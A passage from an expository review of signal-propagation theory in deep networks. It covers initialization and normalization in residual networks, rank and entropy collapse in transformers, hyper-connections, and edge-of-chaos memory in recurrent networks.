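The number a sets the strength of the branch. A small difference δ between two signals becomes δ + aJδ, where J is the branch's Jacobian. The squared length of this sum is |δ|² + a²|Jδ|² plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the branch's random weights have mean zero. If the branch alone would multiply the squared difference by χ, the whole block multiplies it by

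1 + a²χ

This factor is never below 1, so on average neither differences nor gradients can vanish, but they can explode. With a = 1 and χ = 1, each block doubles the squared difference, so L blocks multiply it by 2ᴸ, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 blocks. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) show in *Fixup Initialization* that the signal's mean square also doubles at each block under He's rule, and that the resulting huge outputs force some gradients to be large.

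With a² = 1/L the total growth is (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which is 2.69 for 50 blocks and never exceeds e ≈ 2.72. Small errors in the weights then have little effect. If they make χ 0.8 instead of 1, a plain 100-layer network multiplies the squared difference by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a network of 100 residual blocks multiplies it by 2.2. If they make χ 1.25, the plain network multiplies it by 5 billion and the residual network by 3.5.

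Multiplying out the product shows why. Each term corresponds to a route through the network that passes through some branches and skips the rest. With a² = 1/L and χ = 1, routes that skip every branch account for 37% of the squared difference at the output, routes through one branch for another 37%, and routes through two for 18%, so an error in χ is compounded once or twice instead of 100 times. Residual networks also keep working when someone removes a layer, which is partly why other researchers have described them as ensembles of shallow networks.

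Normalization before each branch has a similar effect without anyone choosing a. It rescales the branch's input to a standard size, so every branch adds about the same amount. If the input and each branch output have mean square 1, the signal's mean square is l when it reaches block l. The normalization step divides the squared difference by l, so the block multiplies it by 1 + 1/l. The product over L blocks is

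2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (L + 1)/L = L + 1

After 100 blocks, the squared difference and the mean square of the signal are both 101 times larger, so the difference stays the same size relative to the signal. The scale of the weights cancels out because weights that quadruple what each branch adds also quadruple the accumulated signal that normalization divides by. Alekseev (2026) notes in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* that residual networks with layer normalization before each block therefore show this slow growth for any weight initialization.

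Differences between inputs also fade more slowly. In a plain ReLU network, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.996 after 100 layers. The same calculation gives about 0.64 after 100 normalized residual blocks, a level a plain network reaches after three or four layers.

### Residual networks without normalization

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended mean-field theory to fully connected residual networks with no normalization and a = 1. With tanh, each branch output stays between −1 and 1 before the final weights, so the signal's mean square grows only in proportion to depth. As it grows, more neurons saturate and the average squared slope falls as 1/√l. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives a squared gradient that grows from the last layer to the first by roughly

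exp(1.06 σw √L)

in the simplest version of the network. For σw = 1 and 100 layers this is about 40,000, or 200 in typical size. Similarity between inputs also approaches its final value slowly, as a power of depth with an exponent between 0.36 and 0.5, whatever positive values the weight and bias variances take. A plain tanh network has this kind of slow change only on the critical curve. Yang and Schoenholz say that residual networks "hover over the boundary between stability and chaos".

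In MNIST experiments with tanh residual networks, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was about 170/L, where L is the number of layers. That is 1.7 at 100 layers and 0.85 at 200, so a rule that ignores depth, such as Glorot and Bengio's or He's, can't be the best choice for a residual network.

The results for ReLU gave less support to the idea of neutral stability. Activity in ReLU residual networks grows exponentially with depth, and in one simulation the numbers became too large for the computer after about 100 layers. Yet the most accurate networks were just short of this limit, so choosing the settings with the least gradient growth would have given worse accuracy. Yang and Schoenholz found that the weight gradients did not explode, because each one is the product of an error signal, which grows on the way back, and the sending neuron's activity, which is smaller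 in earlier layers by the same factor. Accuracy instead tracked how far apart the network pushed two different inputs.

### What normalization repairs and what it breaks

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples. Layer normalization does the same across the neurons of a layer for a single example. Both keep the signal at a fixed size throughout training even if the weights are badly scaled, which no initialization can do.

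In a plain ReLU network, however, they also make differences grow. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated inputs produce outputs with a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32. Subtracting the mean removes this common part, which is 32% of the mean square. Rescaling the remaining 68% to full size then multiplies squared differences by

1 / (1 − 1/π) = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467

Without normalization the factor would be 1. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) calculate the factor for layer normalization placed after each ReLU in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. Over 20 layers it is about 2,100, and the outputs for almost any two inputs end up nearly unrelated. Normalization therefore stops the network from making all outputs alike, but it also makes the network chaotic.

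*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) found that squared gradients grow by the same factor of 1.467 per layer in ReLU networks with large batches and no skip connections. It proved that gradients explode with any activation function if the examples in a batch all end up equally similar to one another, as they do with most functions in use. Changing the weight variance does not help, because normalization cancels the change. Growth is slowest when the network is linear, at (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer for batches of B examples, which is 1.008 for B = 128. Yang and colleagues also showed that, at initialization, batch normalization pushes the singular values of each layer's Jacobian away from 1, whereas the paper that introduced the method had conjectured that it might bring them close to 1.

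In their experiments on MNIST, ReLU networks with batch normalization could not be trained beyond about 50 layers, whatever the batch size. This probably explains why batch normalization hurt Hayou and colleagues' 200-layer networks. Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite their exploding gradients, because the first training step largely corrected them. The huge gradients made the weights in the early layers huge, and with batch normalization a larger weight receives a smaller gradient. In deeper networks, the early weights grew so large that their gradients became too small, and those layers then barely changed.

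Skip connections slow the growth of the squared difference. In the calculation for normalized blocks, block l multiplies it by about 1 + 1.467/l instead of 1.467, so over 50 blocks it grows by a factor of about 250 instead of 200 million.

### Residual networks that need no normalization

If normalization helps mainly by shrinking each branch relative to the signal, a designer could shrink the branches directly. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma derived how much to shrink them from the size of a training step. Updates to the L branches all push the output in similar directions, so each should contribute about 1/L of the total change. In a branch that multiplies its input by two weights, a₁ and a₂, a gradient step on a₂ changes the output in proportion to a₁², so a₁ should be 1/√L. The same scaling keeps the total growth near e.

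Fixup starts the last layer of each branch at zero and scales down the initial weights of the other layers. In a network with 100 two-layer branches, the first layer of each branch starts with a tenth of its usual weights. Fixup also adds a few trainable constants. After one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, it matched the accuracy of batch normalization at every depth up to 10,000 layers. Two alternatives that only kept the size of the signal steady failed beyond 100 layers at the same learning rate. Over full training runs, Fixup needed extra regularization (techniques that discourage memorizing the training data) to match batch normalization on new images.

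*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler change, based on Pennington and colleagues' work on dynamical isometry. ReZero multiplies the residual branch of each block by a trainable number that starts at zero. The untrained network then copies its input to its output, so every singular value of its Jacobian is exactly 1, even with ReLU.

In 32-layer fully connected networks, ReZero fitted the CIFAR-10 training images 7 to 15 times faster than the alternatives, and a 10,000-layer version could be trained on a laptop. Its effect on accuracy was mixed in convolutional networks, which kept their batch normalization. The error on new images rose from 6.27% to 6.58% with 56 layers and fell from 6.24% to 5.93% with 110, though that fall is about as large as the uncertainty. Both networks trained faster, and the 110-layer one reached 80% accuracy after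 14 passes through the data instead of 23.

### Removing skip connections too

Martens and colleagues' Deep Kernel Shaping applies to plain networks. They argue that the edge of chaos is the wrong target because it fixes only what one layer does to nearly identical signals, regardless of depth. They instead require the whole network to keep unrelated inputs unrelated and to multiply a small squared distance by about 1.5. In a plain 100-layer network, each layer then has a growth factor χ1 of 1.004, slightly on the chaotic side. With a factor of exactly 1, unrelated inputs would stay unrelated only if the network were linear, and a nearly linear network is slow to learn anything nonlinear.

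To reach the target, they replace the activation function φ(x) with γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and calculate the four constants before training. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a 101-layer residual network without its skip connections and normalization. It trained as fast as the intact network only with K-FAC or Shampoo, two optimizers that also estimate the curvature of the loss, and was slower with stochastic gradient descent. It also overfitted more, so its accuracy on new images was lower even with K-FAC.

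In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) improved accuracy on new images with "tailored rectifiers", leaky ReLUs whose slope for negative inputs depends on the network's depth. They choose the slope so that two unrelated inputs come out of the network with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For 100 layers and a target of 0.9, the slope is about 0.57. At the start of training, this network makes inputs more similar by about as much as a dozen ordinary ReLU layers would, and it changes their similarity in exactly the same way as a residual network with weak branches.

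The table gives their accuracy on new ImageNet images after 90 passes through the training data.

| Network | 50 layers, gradient descent | 50 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, gradient descent | 101 layers, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual network | 76.3% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Plain ReLU at its critical point | 63.7% | 72.6% | 41.6% | 71.8% |
| The same with batch normalization | 72.6% | 72.8% | 43.4% | 67.6% |
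| The same with layer normalization | 58.1% | 72.7% | 28.6% | 72.0% |
| Plain with tailored rectifiers | 71.0% | 74.6% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| Tailored rectifiers and skip connections, no normalization | 76.0% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 77.8% |

Normalization alone did not make up for missing skip connections. Tailored rectifiers nearly closed the gap in residual networks without normalization. They also greatly improved the 101-layer plain network trained with gradient descent, but it was still about 8 points short of the standard residual network. Doubling the training time and using K-FAC reduced the gap to 0.6 points at 50 layers and 1.7 at 101. Gradient descent matched K-FAC on the 50-layer plain network, but it needed just over twice as many passes through the data. Plain networks use less memory when they run, because the copies kept for skip connections take up about 40% of the memory for intermediate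 results in a standard 50-layer residual network.

Deep Kernel Shaping keeps unrelated inputs unrelated, while tailored rectifiers make them 90% similar, yet both work far better than initialization at the edge of chaos. The exact similarity therefore seems to matter less than keeping depth from erasing the differences between inputs.

### Mixing activation functions

Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, reach a critical point in a plain network by giving its neurons different activation functions. Each neuron permanently receives either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a small signal with mean square q, the mean squared output is about q − 2q² for tanh and q/4 + (3/16)q² for Swish. The q² terms make the signal fade in tanh networks and grow in Swish networks. With a share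 p of Swish neurons they cancel when

(3/16) p = 2 (1 − p)

which gives p = 32/35, or 0.91. In simulations with larger inputs (q = 1) the balance point was about 0.83. The signal then keeps its size from layer to layer as it does with ReLU, but the activation functions are smooth, which matters for methods that need second derivatives.

The balance concerns the size of the signal. Swish is curved at zero, so Combette and colleagues' analysis implies that inputs should still become more alike with depth. Lesser and Chowdhury found the best accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at intermediate mixtures, but their networks had only two hidden layers. They say that networks this shallow gain little from tuning the mixture, so the improvement may come from having two kinds of neuron rather than from criticality. Nobody has yet shown that the method helps a deep network train.

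### Did the theory predict, explain or produce these designs?

Skip connections and batch normalization were both in use by 2015, a year before Poole et al. and Schoenholz et al. published their papers, so mean-field theory did not predict them. The theory later explained why skip connections make tuning unnecessary, and it corrected a wrong guess about batch normalization. It also correctly predicted new results, such as the depth at which plain networks with batch normalization can no longer be trained, and that the best weight variance for tanh residual networks falls as depth increases.

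ReZero, Deep Kernel Shaping and tailored rectifiers all came out of the theory. Fixup is a partial case, since its inventors reached the same scaling by analyzing gradients and training steps. The most successful of these designs keep the skip connections and replace only normalization. Plain networks have come close to residual ones only with a stronger optimizer or much longer training. Zhang, Botev and Martens suspect that removing skip connections and normalization gives the loss a less favorable curvature, which slows gradient descent. If so, a theory of how signals travel through an untrained network can't close the rest of the gap, because the difficulty arises during training.

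## Does the theory carry over to transformers?

The theory carries over only in part. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also need signals and gradients that neither fade nor explode. But they mix the parts of each input together, which can erase the differences between those parts. No setting meets all of these requirements exactly, so the theory describes a workable range of settings instead of an edge.

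### Attention makes tokens alike

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers alternate between attention, which mixes the tokens, and a small ordinary network called the MLP, which processes every token separately. Attention multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

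Aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ)

The output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by Aᵢⱼ. A skip connection then adds this output to the old token.

Mean-field theory for plain networks compares two inputs that pass through the network separately. In a transformer, the tokens in a sequence influence one another, so the quantity to preserve is the similarity between them.

If two tokens are represented by the numbers 1 and 0, and each is updated with a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, one round of averaging turns them into 0.6 and 0.4. Their mean is still 0.5, but their difference has fallen from 1 to 0.2. Two more rounds with the same weights would reduce it to 0.04 and then 0.008.

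The difference between tokens shrinks even faster with real attention, because the weights come from comparing the tokens, and similar tokens get nearly equal weights. The factor that multiplies the difference shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, so the sequence is closer to 1, 0.2, 0.0016 and 0.0000000008. Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas proved in 2021 that tokens converge doubly exponentially with depth in a random transformer without skip connections. Layer normalization and MLPs only slow the convergence. This is called rank collapse, because a table whose rows are all the same has rank 1.

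### Why collapsed tokens can't learn to attend

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that rank collapse makes the gradients of the query and key matrices zero. If all tokens are the same, their weighted average is the same whatever the attention weights, so changing a query or a key has no effect on the output. The value matrix still receives a gradient.

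Tokens don't have to be identical for this to matter. For tokens of standard size with correlation ρ, Noci and colleagues' formulas give the squared gradient of the query matrix, divided by that of the value matrix, as approximately

(1 − ρ)² (n + d) / (d (1 + ρ(n − 1)))

where n is the number of tokens. With n = d = 512, the ratio is 2 for unrelated tokens, 0.002 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.00004 at ρ = 0.9.

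Skip connections slow the collapse. Suppose that attention is nearly uniform, as it is at ordinary initializations, and multiply its output by a strength α before adding it to the token. Let q be the mean square of a token and p the average product of two different tokens, so that ρ = p/q. In a long sequence the average token has a mean square of about p, so the layer adds α²p to both q and p. The gap q − p stays the same while p grows, and therefore each attention layer multiplies

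ρ / (1 − ρ) by 1 + α²

With α = 1, tokens that start at a correlation of 0.2 reach 0.94 after six layers and 0.999 after twelve. With α² = 1/L, where L is the number of layers, they end at about 0.4 however deep the network is. The same scaling limits the growth of differences in other residual networks. The calculation leaves out the curvature of the MLPs, which would make tokens even more alike.

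Noci and colleagues tested the idea on German-to-English translation, using transformers with six encoder and six decoder blocks. With gradient descent and layer normalization, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 31.4. Removing the normalization and scaling the branches by 1/√L raised it to 32.8. Multiplying the attention scores by a constant τ, chosen to bring the query and key gradients up to the size of the value gradients, raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of the standard recipe with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight. They suggest that Adam suits transformers partly because it corrects this mismatch between gradients.

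The same concern with signal sizes later led to much deeper models. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) introduced DeepScaleLM, a scheme that keeps the size of outputs and gradients constant from layer to layer, and used it to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

### Two boundaries and four phases

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, extended the theory of order and chaos from plain networks to whole transformer blocks. A sequence of 256 tokens has 32,896 sizes and pairwise products to track, so they assumed that all tokens start with the same size and all pairs with the same similarity. A random transformer preserves this symmetry on average, so the two numbers q and p describe the whole sequence.

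In this picture, attention pulls tokens together, and a tanh MLP with large enough weights pushes them apart. In the ordered phase, all tokens collapse onto one direction. In the chaotic phase, they spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, which also erases the original pattern of similarities. With branches of strength 1/√8, the boundary between the phases is at an MLP weight scale σw of about 2. On the boundary, tokens still converge, but the distance between them falls only as 1/L, similar to the fading at the edge of chaos in plain networks.

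In a plain network of constant width, gradients and differences between inputs both scale by the factor χ1 at each layer. In a transformer, each has its own exponent. Attention shrinks differences between tokens but passes on any change that all of them share. If the MLP is strong enough to restore the differences, the shared changes grow and the gradient explodes. Tokens can therefore be ordered or chaotic, and in either case gradients can vanish or explode, which gives four phases. The boundary between order and chaos lies close to the boundary between vanishing and exploding gradients when the branches are weak compared with the skip connections, so the 1/√L scaling nearly satisfies both conditions.

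Cowsik and colleagues then trained 16-layer transformers to classify photographs of food into 101 categories, varying the branch strength and σw. The lowest loss on test images rose as either exponent moved away from zero, and some networks with one exponent at zero still did badly. A fitted formula using only the two starting exponents predicted the final loss closely. Cowsik and colleagues call having both exponents at zero necessary and sufficient for a low test loss. That is a strong claim to base on one dataset, 15 passes through the data and a formula fitted to the same runs. The tested settings also ranged from good to very bad, so the exponents may be less useful for choosing between two sensible initializations.

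The symmetry assumption doesn't hold for language models that generate text, since each token can attend only to earlier ones. Cowsik and colleagues measured the exponents numerically for this case and found a similar map, with both boundaries at smaller weights. A more serious weakness was their assumption that the sum in softmax's denominator stays close to its expected value, which fails when a few scores are much higher than the rest.

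### When a few tokens take all the weight

In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2026) replaced this approximation with a result from statistical physics. The random energy model describes a system with many possible states, each with a random energy. Softmax has the same form as the model's formula for the probability of each state, with attention scores in place of energies and the scale of the query and key weights in place of the inverse temperature. Below a critical temperature, the system freezes into a few states. Similarly, attention locks onto a few tokens when the query and key weights exceed a critical scale.

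A short calculation shows where this happens. Let β be the standard deviation of the scores, and treat them as independent Gaussian numbers. The expected value of e^s is then e^(β²/2), and most of it comes from scores that are about β standard deviations above the mean. But the highest of n scores is typically only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. When β exceeds

βc = √(2 ln n)

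a typical sequence contains no score high enough to produce the expected sum, and its few highest scores make up most of the actual one. The critical value is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. If the tokens already have correlation ρ, part of each score is common to all of them and cancels out, so the critical value is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ).

Common initialization rules give a β of about 1, far below the critical value. With 1,000 unrelated tokens, the attention weights are then about as concentrated as if 370 tokens shared them equally. When β is twice the critical value, they are about as concentrated as if two tokens shared them equally.

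Giorlandino and Goldt describe a failure on each side of βc:

- **Below βc**, attention averages over many tokens and causes rank collapse unless the skip connection is strong enough.
- **Above βc**, tokens remain distinct, because each one copies from only a few others. But the weights have lost their spread, which is called entropy collapse, and training becomes unstable.

The minimum strength of the skip connection increases with depth. The simplified rule for ρ/(1 − ρ) gives a rough estimate. If tokens start with a correlation of 0.2, keeping it below 0.9 requires a skip connection about 1.7 times as strong as the attention branch with 12 attention layers, and 4 times as strong with 60. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate the minimum for complete blocks, including layer normalization and the MLP. Their method produces a trainability diagram, which maps the initial settings that allow a given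 architecture to train. They tested it on a 60-layer BERT model, a transformer that learns language by filling in missing words, and the results supported the theory.

Starting exactly at βc does not solve the problem. Below βc, the gradients of the queries and keys vanish as sequences become longer, because moving a little weight among many tokens hardly changes their average. Above βc, entropy collapse begins. At realistic sequence lengths, the gradients below βc are small but usable, so the trainable region is a compromise between weak gradients and concentrated attention. Noci and colleagues make one such compromise with their constant τ, which strengthens the gradients by raising β.

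### Transformers without layer normalization

In 2025, researchers proposed replacing layer normalization in transformers with a simple curve applied to each number separately. Dynamic Tanh uses tanh(αh), where h is the number and α is now a trainable scale, and Derf uses the similar error function. They proposed this because a plot of layer normalization's output against its input looks much like such a curve.

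Alekseev finds that attention does not change the pattern known from residual networks. Squared gradients grow as a power of depth with layer normalization, but roughly like e^√(b/λ) over b blocks with the replacements, where λ is a constant. Following earlier work on residual networks, he calls the replacements subcritical. This is confusing because the gradients grow, while in the brain literature "subcritical" describes activity that dies out.

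The difference matters mainly at depth. By his formulas, with standard weights and α = 1, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 4 over 12 blocks in both designs. Over 128 blocks, the factor is roughly 20 with layer normalization and 250 with Derf. Larger weights can raise the growth exponent without limit in Derf networks, whereas it never exceeds 1 with layer normalization. The replacements do have one advantage in this theory, because layer normalization lets tokens drift slowly toward perfect similarity, while tanh-like curves stop the drift at a correlation of about 0.66 with standard weights.

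Alekseev trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Models with layer normalization learned at about the same speed at every depth he tried and tolerated weights up to four times the usual size. Derf models learned more slowly as depth increased and failed beyond a certain depth. Starting with a smaller α allowed deeper models to learn, but starting at α = 0.1 slowed learning considerably. Lower learning rates and a longer warmup (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training) also helped.

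He ran each setting once, and most runs lasted only 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the experiments show where instabilities occur but don't measure final accuracy. They support the prediction that these models need more careful tuning. With a small α, the instability may lie beyond the depths people normally use.

### Hyper-connections at scale

The clearest large-scale test of signal propagation in a transformer comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied hyper-connections, a 2024 design that replaces the single path of skip connections with several parallel streams. Each layer mixes the streams by multiplying them by a small learned matrix H, then adds the output of its branch. An ordinary skip connection is the special case with one stream and H = 1, which passes the signal through unchanged.

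With learned matrices, a signal passing from an early layer to a late one is multiplied by many H's. An average gain of 1.1 per layer would compound to 3,000 after 84 layers. Xie and colleagues measured a peak gain of nearly 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

Their remedy requires H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that every entry is nonnegative and every row and column adds up to 1. For example, with two streams, H might keep 0.9 of each stream and take 0.1 from the other, so strengths of 3 and 1 become 2.8 and 1.2, which still total 4. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the total stays the same at any depth, and no mixture of streams can grow. To obtain H, the network makes all the learned entries positive and then rescales rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is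 only approximately doubly stochastic, so the peak gain was about 1.6 instead of exactly 1.

The table compares the three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model. The last three columns give scores on tests of difficult reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Design | Peak gain | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skip connections | 1 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 59.0 |
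| Hyper-connections | nearly 3,000 | 48.9 | 53.2 | 63.0 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | about 1.6 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |

The constrained model's gradients were as smooth as the ordinary model's, and it beat the unconstrained model on seven of eight tests. It took 6.7% longer to train than the ordinary model. The unconstrained model still beat the ordinary one on all eight tests despite its enormous gain, so most of the improvement came from having several streams. The constraint added stability and a smaller improvement in scores. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek later used constrained hyper-connections with four streams in its V4-Pro and V4-Flash models.

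The edge of chaos has little to do with this success. Xie and colleagues start from the older observation that skip connections work because they pass the signal on unchanged, and they enforce that property throughout training instead of only at initialization. Their constraint preserves the average of the streams but not the differences between them. If every layer mixed two streams in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, their difference would shrink by a factor of 0.8 at each layer and fall to about 1% after 20 layers, unless the branches restored it. Xie and colleagues regard this mixing as useful, and a network can avoid it by learning matrices close to the identity. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) analyzes the average and the differences as separate channels and also considers isometric mixing matrices, which preserve both.

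## Does neutral stability help recurrent networks?

Neutral stability helps recurrent networks remember, because a direction in which disturbances neither grow nor shrink can hold information for a long time. A useful network needs only some such directions, and how many depends on the task. A recurrent network feeds its neurons' activity back to the same neurons and applies the same weights at every time step. The usual training method, backpropagation through time, treats these steps as layers, so a recurrent network processing a sequence of 1,000 inputs acts like a plain network with 1,000 layers.

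### Chaos above a gain of 1

In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers worked out when a large random recurrent network becomes chaotic. In a version of their model with separate time steps, the activity changes as

h(t+1) = W tanh(h(t))

where h(t) lists the inputs to the neurons at time t. The weights in W are random, with mean zero and variance g²/N for N neurons, and g is the gain. Tanh has slope 1 at zero, so each step multiplies a small disturbance of the silent network by W. In a large network, the eigenvalues of W fill a disc of radius g. If g is below 1, every disturbance dies out. If g is above 1, disturbances grow in some directions until the flat parts of the tanh curve limit them, and the activity never settles. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the two phases as silence and "asynchronous chaos", in which each neuron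 fluctuates strongly while the average over the network stays at zero.

Plain tanh networks without biases have the same boundary, with σw² in place of g². The match comes from the annealed approximation, which redraws the weights at every time step, turning T steps of a recurrent network into a random feedforward network with T layers. Legenstein and Maass report in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?* (2005) that this approximation agrees surprisingly well with simulations of on-off networks whose connections stay fixed.

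A recurrent network reuses the same weight matrix W, so without an activation function it shrinks the same directions at every step, whereas successive layers of a random feedforward network shrink unrelated directions. At g = 1, the eigenvalues of W are spread evenly over the unit disc, so a fraction 1 − r² of them have magnitude greater than r. Only 2% exceed 0.99 in magnitude, and half are below 0.71. A random recurrent network at the critical gain therefore has a few nearly neutral directions and many in which information fades within a few steps.

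Even chaotic networks lose information in most directions. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of such networks, not just the largest. The activity occupied far fewer dimensions than there were neurons, which means most exponents were negative.

### Do random networks compute best at the boundary?

In reservoir computing, researchers leave the recurrent weights random and train only a simple readout, which calculates the answer from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. This shows what the random network contributes. Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of on-off neurons that received a changing input signal. They concluded that such networks can perform complex computations on time series only near the boundary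 between order and chaos.

In a companion paper, *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein gave each neuron inputs from K randomly chosen others and varied the mean and variance of the weights. To find the boundary between order and chaos, they followed two copies of a network that received the same input but started in different states. The network is critical if a neuron changes its output with probability 1/K when one of its K inputs flips. Each neuron feeds K others on average, so one flip then causes one more on average, giving a branching ratio of 1 for differences between the copies.

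The same count explains an older result that Legenstein and Maass describe. In 1969, Stuart Kauffman simulated networks in which each element computed a random yes-or-no function of K others. Flipping one input of a random function changes its output half the time, so one flip causes K/2 others on average. The transition from order to chaos therefore comes at K = 2.

Natschläger and colleagues trained readouts on two tasks. One was to tell whether the number of ones among three successive past inputs was odd, at increasing delays. The other was to compute random yes-or-no functions of the last five inputs, with performance averaged over 50 functions. Readouts did best on both tasks near the critical line. Ordered networks lose information about their inputs too soon. Chaotic networks amplify differences in their starting states, so the effect of recent inputs is hard to identify.

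They also gave each neuron a rule for finding the boundary. A neuron estimates how likely its output is to change after a single flip, then strengthens its incoming weights by a small percentage if that probability is below 1/K and weakens them if it is above. With this rule, networks that started far into the ordered or chaotic phase came to perform about as well as networks set to the critical point in advance.

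These tasks favor the boundary because they need both memory and a calculation that a weighted sum cannot do. In 2020, Benjamin Cramer and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on task difficulty, using spiking neurons on a brain-inspired chip. They varied the strength of the input to move the network toward or away from the critical point, which in their study was the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads. Being near this boundary improved performance on complex tasks that needed a lot of memory but reduced it on simple tasks. When only the latest input matters, a network that retains old inputs for a long time has more irrelevant information to filter out.

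Taro Toyoizumi and Larry Abbott calculated in 2011 how well a readout can reconstruct a weak input from the activity of a random network. Performance was high at the edge of chaos and fell on both sides, but much more slowly on the chaotic side. This suggests that if the gain cannot be tuned exactly, it is safer to set it slightly too high than slightly too low.

Inputs also move the boundary. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias, in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016), found that a changing input suppresses chaos, so the transition to chaos requires much stronger connections than a stability calculation at a single moment suggests. At connection strengths between the suggested and actual transitions, disturbances grow for a while but eventually die out, and the network's memory for a sequence of inputs is best. The best setting in their model is therefore not at the edge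 of chaos, although it would appear chaotic in a calculation that ignored the input's long-term effect.

### Memory along a neutral direction

A neutral direction can store a number. For example, suppose a single neuron without an activation function multiplies its activity by w at each step and adds any new input. If w = 1, it keeps the sum of all its inputs. If w is slightly below or above 1, the stored value fades or grows exponentially, like a difference passing through a deep network.

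Neuroscientists use neutral stability to explain how the eyes hold still. Brief commands set how fast the eyes move, and a circuit in the brainstem adds them up into a steady signal that holds the eyes in their new position. In 1996, Sebastian Seung modeled the circuit as a line attractor, a line of stable firing patterns, one for each eye position. Disturbances away from the line die out, while the line is a neutral direction. If the neurons' activity would fade in 0.1 seconds without feedback, holding a position for 20 seconds requires feedback that replaces 99.5% of the loss.

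Neutral memory is fragile because it preserves errors as well as it preserves signals. If each step adds an independent random error of about 0.01, the total error is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000.

A more robust memory returns to its stored value after a small disturbance. A tanh neuron with w = 2 has two stable states, at about +0.96 and −0.96, so it can store a yes or a no. Any disturbance that doesn't carry it past zero dies out. But the slope at each stable state is about 0.17, so after ten steps only about a sixty-millionth of a small change is left. The error signal shrinks by the same factor as it travels back through those steps, so training can't teach the network which early input it should have stored.

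Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed in 1994 that this dilemma is general. A network that stores information robustly against noise must shrink small disturbances, which makes the gradient vanish over time. A neutrally stable network avoids the vanishing gradient but loses the protection against noise.

### Designs that impose neutrality

**Orthogonal and unitary weights.** Orthogonal weights preserve a signal's length in every direction over many time steps, as they do over many layers. Unitary matrices are the complex-number equivalent of orthogonal matrices. In 2016, Martin Arjovsky, Amar Shah and Yoshua Bengio built a recurrent network whose weight matrix stays unitary throughout training. In a test, it repeated a short sequence after a delay of 500 steps, while a standard gated network did no better than one without memory.

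The constraint has drawbacks. Such a matrix can't shrink anything, so the network can't use it to discard irrelevant inputs, and it doesn't stop an activation function from shrinking the signal. In 2017, Eugene Vorontsov and colleagues loosened the constraint by varying amounts and found that enforcing it strictly could slow training and worsen performance.

**Antisymmetric weights.** Bo Chang and colleagues (2019) derived their design from equations in continuous time. If the matrix Ω is antisymmetric, meaning that the weight from neuron i to neuron j is minus the weight from j to i, the equation dx/dt = Ωx makes the activity rotate without growing or shrinking. A computer has to use steps of some size η, however, so the update becomes

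x(t+1) = x(t) + ηΩx(t)

This always overshoots the circle. A rotation of frequency ω grows by a factor of √(1 + η²ω²) per step. With η = 0.1 and ω = 1, the factor is only 1.005, but it compounds to about 145 over 1,000 steps. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues subtract a small multiple of the activity. In this example, they would have to subtract about 0.05ηx(t) per step. The correction is approximate because no single multiple exactly balances every frequency.

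The antisymmetric network was tested on images read one pixel at a time. It outperformed ordinary gated networks on tasks that needed long memory and matched them where short memory was enough, despite being simpler. In another test, a picture arrived row by row in 32 steps, followed by almost 1,000 steps of noise. The ordinary gated network did little better than guessing, while the antisymmetric one still classified many pictures correctly.

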